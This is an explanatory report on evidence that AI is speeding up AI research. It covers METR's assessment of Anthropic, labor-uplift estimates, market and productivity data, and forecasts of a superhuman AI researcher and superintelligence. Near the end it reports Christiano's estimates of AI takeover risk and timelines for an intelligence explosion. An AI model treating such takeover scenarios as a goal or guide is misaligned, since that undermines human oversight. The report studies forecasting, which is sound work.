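The stock market provided an unplanned test of the financial part of the loop in the fall of 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on October 6. Three weeks later, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after it announced its results. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but total revenue and profit were below expectations, and the company was spending more cash than it brought in.

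A broader fall followed the midterm elections in early November. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 4.4 percent on November 5, after voters backed limits on data centers. The Nasdaq was by then more than 10 percent below its record. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also linked the losses to the vote. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the data center capacity that the United States expected to add in 2028.

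The losses were heaviest among companies that depend on borrowing. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), Amazon fell 2.5 percent that day, while CoreWeave and Nebius, two smaller firms that rent out AI computing power, fell 12 and 15 percent. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record. Interest rates had already risen in late summer, and each additional percentage point costs a company with $10 billion of debt $100 million a year once it refinances.

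On December 4, the Nasdaq fell another 2.4 percent, to 24,187. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current pace) of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target. Some of the day's losses had little to do with AI demand. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) puts more weight on a report that the chipmaker Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late.

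OpenAI's flat revenue is more direct evidence about the loop, since revenue did not rise after the company released a better model, GPT-6.2. This evidence is weak because the model had been available for only a couple of weeks, and some customers may have moved to competitors, whose own spending would keep the wider loop going. Estimates of AI revenue can also be badly wrong. In October, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, when earlier reports had implied about $70 billion.

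The test has so far shown that financing can become harder within weeks even while AI systems keep improving, but not yet that harder financing slows the research. The four largest companies gave their latest spending plans in late October, before the November fall, and any data center they had under construction was still worth finishing if it could earn more than the remaining cost. If the fall slows the loop, the effect should appear in investment plans for 2027 and in the capacity that opens in 2028 and later.

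### Little sign in output so far

In the NBER model, higher output pays for the research. The real economy shows little sign of this yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that pace, output per hour would double in about 33 years. The money for the AI investment boom therefore comes mostly from the profits of older businesses and from investors who expect AI to earn money later.

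Low productivity growth is weaker evidence about the technological feedback. A few companies could completely automate their own research before it visibly affected an economy with well over 100 million workers. Data centers under construction produce nothing yet, and organizations are often slow to adopt new tools. But investment can't outgrow the rest of the economy for long. If the four companies kept increasing their spending by 84 percent a year, it would reach about $28 trillion in 2032, close to the size of the US economy today. Unless AI greatly raises output before then, spending growth will have to slow.

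### Which part would set the pace?

If software progress were very fast, new data centers would arrive too late to matter much at first. In the earlier case, with *r* at 2 and a first doubling of six months, an explosion that began today would make software a thousand times more efficient by August 2028, before Meta's data center in Louisiana opened. The chips that companies already had or were about to receive would determine how fast software improved, mainly by limiting how many experiments they could run.

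A company in that position could quickly get more chips for research by taking them away from its customers. If research used a quarter of the company's computing power, switching the rest to research could quadruple that amount within days. The company could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the next data center. Lenders might accept that loss if they believed an explosion was under way, but after the fall of 2026 it would be unwise to count on their doing so.

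Factories and power plants would become more important as the software neared its limits. They would then determine how many AI workers the world could run, and whether growth continued for years after the burst of software progress ended.

If software progress stalled instead, AI companies could improve their systems mainly by using more computing power. Money, chip production, construction and public consent would limit how fast they could add it. The late deliveries and blocked projects of 2026 suggest that construction and consent are already slowing them. Over a longer time, the pace would depend on whether AI could raise output enough to pay for its own expansion. The estimate of five to 20 years applies to this longer process.

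The wider loop matters most when software returns are close to one, as Tadepalli's central estimate suggests they are. More chips could then keep progress accelerating even if better software alone were not quite enough. But that acceleration would depend on chip supply, which takes months or years to respond, so it would probably be spread over years.

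## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The estimates of software returns come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research, so they can't show how much AI contributes to that research now. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR, an outside team, study AI's contribution inside the company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase.

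### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Their work amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try Anthropic's unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that they saw those models' scores and the dates on which most employees got access to them. METR could therefore put models the public never saw on the same timeline as released ones.

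Most of the team judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI designed it, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

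METR gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that slope, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same data, such as those that make different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies, give slopes from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of them fit the data about equally well. Each year, Anthropic would gain about five extra weeks of progress at a slope of 1.1 and almost two extra years at 2.9.

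When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but only weak evidence for a doubling. METR's more confident view also rests on internal data, most of which Anthropic did not allow it to publish.

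### A faster pace or a single jump?

A single unusually good model could make a trend look faster than it is. Suppose the index had kept rising by 15 points a year, but one new model had added an extra 14. The index would have gained 29 points that year, the same as if its pace had increased to 29 points a year. The two cases would differ the next year, when the index would gain only 15 points after a one-time jump but another 29 if the pace had changed.

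Claude Mythos Preview, which began a new and larger family of Anthropic models in early 2026, might have caused such a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a step at Mythos and no other change. But the unreleased models that METR added also lie above the old trend, and they raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. With them included, a jump alone no longer explains the data well, though a jump followed by a smaller acceleration still does. When dprkay redrew the chart this way, the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the slope before it.

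*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that was still active when METR's assessment appeared, offers a rival explanation for the faster pace. On Epoch's public index, the best models in the field began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. The cause was OpenAI's reasoning models, which were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but they did by about the same factor in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may be the same training gain arriving a year later.

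METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. But METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The chart alone can't show how much AI contributed, since OpenAI's earlier break also led to a steady, faster pace.

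If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the credit. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7 as the starting point for the AI Futures Project's new forecasts.

Tom Davidson, who helped develop the standard model of a software intelligence explosion, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the acceleration matters even if AI did not cause most of it. In that case, the same research effort must have produced more progress than he had expected, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. This inference is weaker if the extra progress came from one new training method, because researchers may not find another as good.

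### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Her estimate has three steps, each with its own assumption.

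Cotra begins with *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose effective compute used to double four times a year, with two doublings from additional chips and two from better software. For progress to be twice as fast, it would have to double eight times a year. If chips still provided two of those doublings, software would have to provide six, three times as many as before. If software had provided two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate and that a given gain in the index always takes the same number of doublings.

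The next step is to convert the speedup in software progress into a *labor uplift*, which is how many times as fast researchers must work to produce that speedup. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double the pace of software progress. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, which in the usual economic formula means that progress rises with the square root of labor. Researchers must then work four times as fast to double the pace of software progress, and nine times as fast to triple it.

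Her last step assumes that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human staff grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the labor uplift is now about 10. She doesn't give a formula for this step, but an invented figure of 30 percent shows how it could work. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast, the second step gives an uplift of 2.5², or 6.25. If each further gain also takes 30 percent more research effort than it otherwise would have, the uplift has to be (2.5 × 1.3)², or about 10.6.

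OpenAI's history is a reason to be cautious about the last step. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI kept up its faster pace after 2024 without much help from agents. Rapid growth in staff and computing power may have been enough, and Anthropic could have relied on the same kind of growth.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers think, read and type ten times as fast as people outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, which would lose some time to coordination and duplicated work. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speed-up.

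The result depends heavily on METR's starting figure, which is uncertain. The next table applies Cotra's first two steps to other speeds, assuming AI caused all of the acceleration. The lower number in each range applies if software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, and the higher number applies if half.

| Overall progress, compared with before | Software progress | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|
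| 1.3 times | 1.5–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.7 times | 2.1–2.4 times | 4.2–5.8 |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 |
| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 |

The range that would not have surprised METR therefore runs from researchers working about twice as fast to researchers working 25 times as fast. Changing the weight given to labor makes less difference. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested weighting labor at 55 percent and computing power at 45 percent. Tripling software progress would then take an uplift of 7.4 instead of 9.

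All of this assumes that extra labor can speed up research even when the number of experiments is limited. If experiments had been a strict bottleneck, AI help could not have doubled the pace. Davidson concludes that the acceleration rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck objection, though chips could still become the bottleneck later. His conclusion holds only if METR is right that most of the acceleration came from AI.

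### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic has published a more direct measure of its researchers' output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (Elsewhere the company compares the figure with 2021–2025.) Claude writes more than 80 percent of that code, but the share alone doesn't show how much output has grown. An 80 percent share would mean five times as much code if engineers still wrote as much by hand as before, but it might mean no increase if Claude had only replaced their typing. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

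Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, calculated how much faster research would be if the eightfold figure were accurate. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers spent half their time writing code before AI, and that AI helped with nothing else. Using the same kind of formula as Cotra, this gives a labor uplift of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

This answer barely changes with how easily coding and other research work can substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes, researchers would spend less time coding and more on other work. AI must then have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to produce eight times as much code, and the uplift would be 2.75. If they are good substitutes, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, each hour would have to be only about four times as productive, and the uplift would be 3.1. The conclusion would change only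 if every piece of code needed a matching amount of other work. Amdahl's law would then limit the gain in code output to a factor of two, so the eightfold increase rules this case out.

The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In an early 2025 METR experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become equally wordy, its real output has risen only 4.4-fold, and the uplift in one version of Kwa's model falls to about 2. Researchers may also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as ones that draw elaborate charts of a project's progress, and these add little to research. Kwa settled on 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, but stressed that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

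With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast, because research also depends on computing power. By the logic of Cotra's first step, overall progress would be only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, because part of that progress comes from chips. Eight times as much code would therefore speed up progress by much less than a factor of eight. This is compatible with METR's assessment for the spring of 2026, since METR thinks other factors caused much of the early acceleration.

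A tenfold uplift by October is harder to reconcile with the data on engineers' code output. That output has risen quickly, from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. But in Kwa's model, coding alone could produce a tenfold uplift only if engineers merged 100 times as much code as before. Even if they merged 20 times as much, AI would also have to make all their other work five times as productive. It would have to become very useful within a few months for reading, planning and interpreting experiments.

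### Asking the people who use it

Researchers can also estimate their own uplift. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools at work, and Anthropic has asked its own staff. The table compares their answers with the two derived estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Based on | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | March 2026 | Respondents' view of the value of their work | 2 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | March 2026 | Staff's view of their output | 4 |
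| Kwa | April–June 2026 | Code merged at Anthropic | 2.5 |
| Cotra | October 2026 | METR's estimate of overall progress | About 10 |
| Anthropic's staff polls | October 2026 | Emoji votes on Slack | About 12 |

Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to the October polls. This closeness is weak support for her estimate, because each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The staff polled were also rating only the most capable internal model.

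People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had actually made them about 20 percent slower. Part of that error came from inexperience with the tools, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff today. But people's estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported increase in the value of the work was a factor of between 1.4 and 2. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

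The fourfold figure also drew doubt at the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate of a doubling surprised Greenblatt, who had studied the question closely and expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

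### Research that is hard to grade

Most of this evidence concerns work that someone can check. In one internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster, and the result can be timed. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Claude has also improved at the hardest and least specified coding tasks, where its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent.

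Choosing a research direction is much harder to grade, and models also do worse when they have to use judgment. In METR's November 20 update, public models failed to design useful tests of AI and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, Newsroom America reports. METR could not test the better models that Anthropic's researchers use.

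The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio thinks this gap undermines the case for an intelligence explosion. METR's assessment relies on benchmarks, and companies train their models on the kinds of problems that benchmarks can contain. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that the models have improved at these problems but argues that this doesn't show progress in the other skills they would need to improve themselves.

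He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 that tested some of those skills. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design a study, run it and interpret the results without seeing the papers, and the human researchers then graded their work. The agents handled the engineering but failed at most of the rest. They ignored feedback and did not start over when an approach had clearly failed.

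This is consistent with METR's assessment that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although some researchers had seen "signs of life". For now, a doubling of the pace would have to come mainly from people getting more done with AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they now try many more ideas. Trying more ideas can partly make up for poor judgment about which ones are good, as long as there are enough chips to run the extra experiments.

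METR answers the objection about benchmarks by limiting its claim to well-specified tasks and calling the link to broader ability uncertain. The narrower claim is more accurate, but it leaves open whether AI is also getting better at the parts of research that people still do. The November update starts to address that question, and its results so far are discouraging.

### Can outsiders rely on the estimate?

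Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that finding on trust because they cannot see the redacted evidence.

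Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. This is plausible, since a working method for speeding up AI research would be very valuable to competitors. METR admits that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and it can't publish the redacted details without Anthropic's permission.

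Salvaggio also points out that the assessment appeared just before Anthropic sold shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic". METR says it took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work, and Brinsa reports that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR has a less direct conflict as well, because it needs access to AI companies and notes that it could lose access in the future if it criticizes redactions.

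Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than METR's, even though a company about to sell shares may want to look fast. In April, Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress. In August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its tests were getting too easy for the models (Benzinga, 2026). The private version of the August report gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic had a reason to report a figure below two, because its safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had already crossed its warning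 threshold in July.

METR can't fully answer the objection that it studied only one company. It reported that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, but it had no comparable access to their internal data. If Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI's 2024 methods, competitors that already had those methods might show less acceleration with equally good coding agents. The OpenAI figures above on how often people step in to help its agents don't resolve this, because they measure how independently the agents work, not how much faster OpenAI's models improve.

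## Why do some expect a sudden break, and what do they predict?

METR found that people were still running Anthropic's research and that AI was helping them improve models about twice as fast as before. Those who expect a singularity event think this stage will be short. They argue that once AI systems can do the research without people, each gain will come sooner than the last, and years of progress will fit into a few months.

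Much of the argument for a sudden break depends on copying. A company with one AI system as good as its best researcher can run thousands of them almost at once. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives an illustration in which the explosion begins with 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think 30 times as fast. In hours of thought alone, they equal 900,000 experts. These systems could then work on AI's weaknesses. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, said he expects limitations such as AI's need for huge amounts of training data to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates.

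Mathematics may already have gone through something similar. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Then AI produced a large number of mathematical results, and he began to ask what its success in fields with checkable answers implied for AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. The analogy is imperfect because a computer can check a formal proof without training a model, while testing a new training method may require a large, slow experiment.

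The view that the singularity would be a single event also depends on how slowly companies and governments respond. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks AI companies would need at least several months, and possibly six to 12, to protect their research from theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If AI went from automating research to superintelligence in six months, a company that started securing its research at the beginning of that period might not have finished by the end. Passing a law or negotiating a treaty would usually take longer.

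### Cotra's one-year extrapolation

Cotra estimates that Anthropic now has a tenfold labor uplift, meaning its researchers do a year's worth of their old work in about a month. She expects the uplift to keep growing as the models improve, so the same work will soon take even less time. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

An example shows what "compounds" has to mean for this to happen. An "old year" is the amount of progress Anthropic used to make in twelve months. At twice the old pace, the next old year takes six months. The table shows what happens if each old year then raises the pace by a further fixed percentage. The percentages are invented.

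| Rise in pace after each old year of progress | Months taken by the first four | Old years of progress within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 6, 5, 4.2, 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 6, 4, 2.7, 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | No limit |

Only the last row looks like an event within a year. In the 50 percent case progress also runs away, but only after 18 months, and during the first year people would see less than three years of progress at the old pace. METR's assessment supports the six months at the start of each row, but it provides much less evidence about which row is right, and Cotra's extrapolation depends on that.

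The acceleration in the last row also can't continue for long in practice. The fifth year's worth of progress at the old pace would take 11 days, much less than a full-size training run, so Ord's objection to infinite growth would apply by then. But the first four years' worth would already have arrived in a little over 11 months.

### How many years could fit into one?

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how large and how fast a software intelligence explosion would be. They guessed that there was about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. They defined a year of progress by the recent rate, which includes gains from both chips and software, but assumed that software improvements alone would have to produce it.

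This makes the three-year threshold higher than it sounds. If software normally provides half of all progress, it would have to make six years of its usual progress in one year. If it normally provides two-thirds, it would have to make four and a half. Even so, three years of progress in one is only 50% faster than the doubled pace METR reported at Anthropic, though Anthropic also had more chips every month. People might well experience three years in one as a fast stretch. Ten years in one would be much closer to what Vinge had in mind, but Davidson and Houlden thought it somewhat unlikely.

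To show what the largest gains might mean, Davidson and Houlden use Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for software that is a million times more efficient. The company could run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. That would use a factor of 4,000, and the remaining factor of 250 would make each researcher more capable. The 30,000 experts would become 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a typical one.

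Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. The weakest input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which they estimated partly by asking interviewees for guesses. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than in their simulations, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. His colleague James Tillman has doubts in the other direction about an estimate of the limit that relies on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), that estimate implies an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years.

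### Six ways to date an AI researcher

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project made the most detailed forecast of a sudden break. The group forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

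Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods and one large model to date the SAR.

| What the method extends or simulates | Date of SAR | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | Any further speed-up from automation |
| Labor uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 | Speed-up from automation, and errors in the reports |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Speed-up from automation |
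| Uplift gained with each point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 | Direct evidence of how much AI helped a year ago |
| Davidson's toy model of the software loop | During 2027 | The chance that the loop can't sustain itself |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR | February 2027 | An explanation of why so few of its runs matched |

Research taste is the ability to choose experiments worth running. The first method assumes that AI's taste will keep improving as fast as it has lately. The two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The method based on staff reports assumes that uplift grows exponentially. Lifland and colleagues think uplift may grow faster than that, but also that staff may overrate how much AI helps them.

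The index method starts from the observation that each extra point of measured ability now multiplies AI's usefulness in software research by more than it used to. Lifland and colleagues extend that multiplier's rise in a straight line. If staff reports are accurate, this gives a date of December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole speed-up happened within twelve months, so the line is steeper and the date moves up to July.

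The AI Futures Model simulates many futures with different values for the unknown quantities, and lets automation speed up further automation. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, which is how they interpret METR's result. In half of those, a SAR arrives by February 2027, partly because AI in these futures typically already has the research taste of a median human researcher. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later.

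Most of the simple methods ignore the feedback that the single-event view relies on, so their dates are too late if that feedback is strong. They deserve to be taken seriously because they reach 2027 or 2028 without assuming an explosion. But the six methods are not independent evidence. Most use data from Anthropic, and a serious error in METR's estimate or in the staff reports would affect several at once.

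All the forecasters behind the update now think a SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress much. Together, they leave very little time between the milestones. If a SAR arrived in September 2027, TED-AI would have less than four months to appear before 2028. The expected break would come in that interval, when AI would go from running its own research to beating experts at nearly everything.

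In the same conversation with Patel, Kokotajlo said full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" in 2027 and might come in 2028 or 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who argued the other side, still put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10 to 20 percent.

### Did Christiano change his view or only his dates?

Christiano's position drew attention partly because he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, and later led AI safety at a US government institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center. In three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that AI itself would speed up AI progress, as Nichols (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*.

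Soon afterwards, speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over from humanity in that year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if companies went ahead at full speed. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover within three years at about half if AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

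Constantin writes that he changed his mind because of METR's assessment and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. His forecast and the AI Futures Project's rely on some of the same evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than if they had started from different data.

Christiano was previously the best-known defender of a slow takeoff. He argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI able to transform the world, someone will build a slightly weaker one that already transforms much of it. A slow takeoff in this sense changes the world sooner, because the weaker systems speed up progress before the stronger one arrives.

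Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the world Christiano now describes is, "except for the timing, remarkably close" to the one he might have outlined in 2016. That seems right about the mechanism, since Christiano still expects AI to take over AI development piece by piece, and more capable systems to speed up the next round.

Christiano's change in dates also affects how sudden the transition would look. His earlier account had the whole economy growing unusually fast for several years before the fastest growth began. American productivity figures show no such boom yet, so superintelligence by late 2027 would leave no time for those years. The transition could still be continuous inside an AI company, but to nearly everyone else it would look much like the sudden takeoff he used to argue against. He gives this a one-in-three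 chance, and his earlier account could still prove right in the other two-thirds of cases.

### What is the forecasters' record?

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the single most likely year for the explosion, but Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
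| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a SAR before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's forecasters think a SAR will likely arrive in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) meant the original scenario in *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures, though people often read it as a firm prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast case, since most of the team expected slower progress.

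In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July they raised their estimate to about 75 percent, based on preliminary data. At 65 percent, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff.

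If METR was right, the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario by November. That can be true despite slow progress on other measures, because AI may help research more at a given level of ability than the scenario assumed. But the slow progress is also a reason to suspect that METR's figure is too high.

Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's fast assumptions, their model had given under a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulated futures would pass the filter. The February 2027 date therefore comes from simulated futures that the model's makers had recently thought unlikely. A result this surprising may mean that the model's inputs were wrong, in which case filtering helps. But if its equations were wrong, the remaining futures may match the present for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked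 for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they consider it very unlikely that any errors undermine their main findings.

A similar dispute followed the original forecast. The blogger titotal attacked its mathematics in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is a fair defense of building a model, but it gives less support to precise dates from one that has just missed badly.

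The record of other forecasters gives them better support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Someone who stretched the leaders' six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done well. The same correction to a forecast of superintelligence in a year would put its arrival between late 2027 and late 2029.

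### A long line from a few points

Extrapolations from the May and November figures are also sensitive to small errors in these rough estimates. If AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November, its contribution above normal speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in six months. If the contribution kept growing at that rate, progress would be 3.5 times as fast by May 2027 and 9.6 times as fast by November, which is close to an event. But if the true figure for May was 1.4, the contribution grew only 1.75-fold, and progress in November 2027 would be 3.1 times as fast, which is a period of fast progress.

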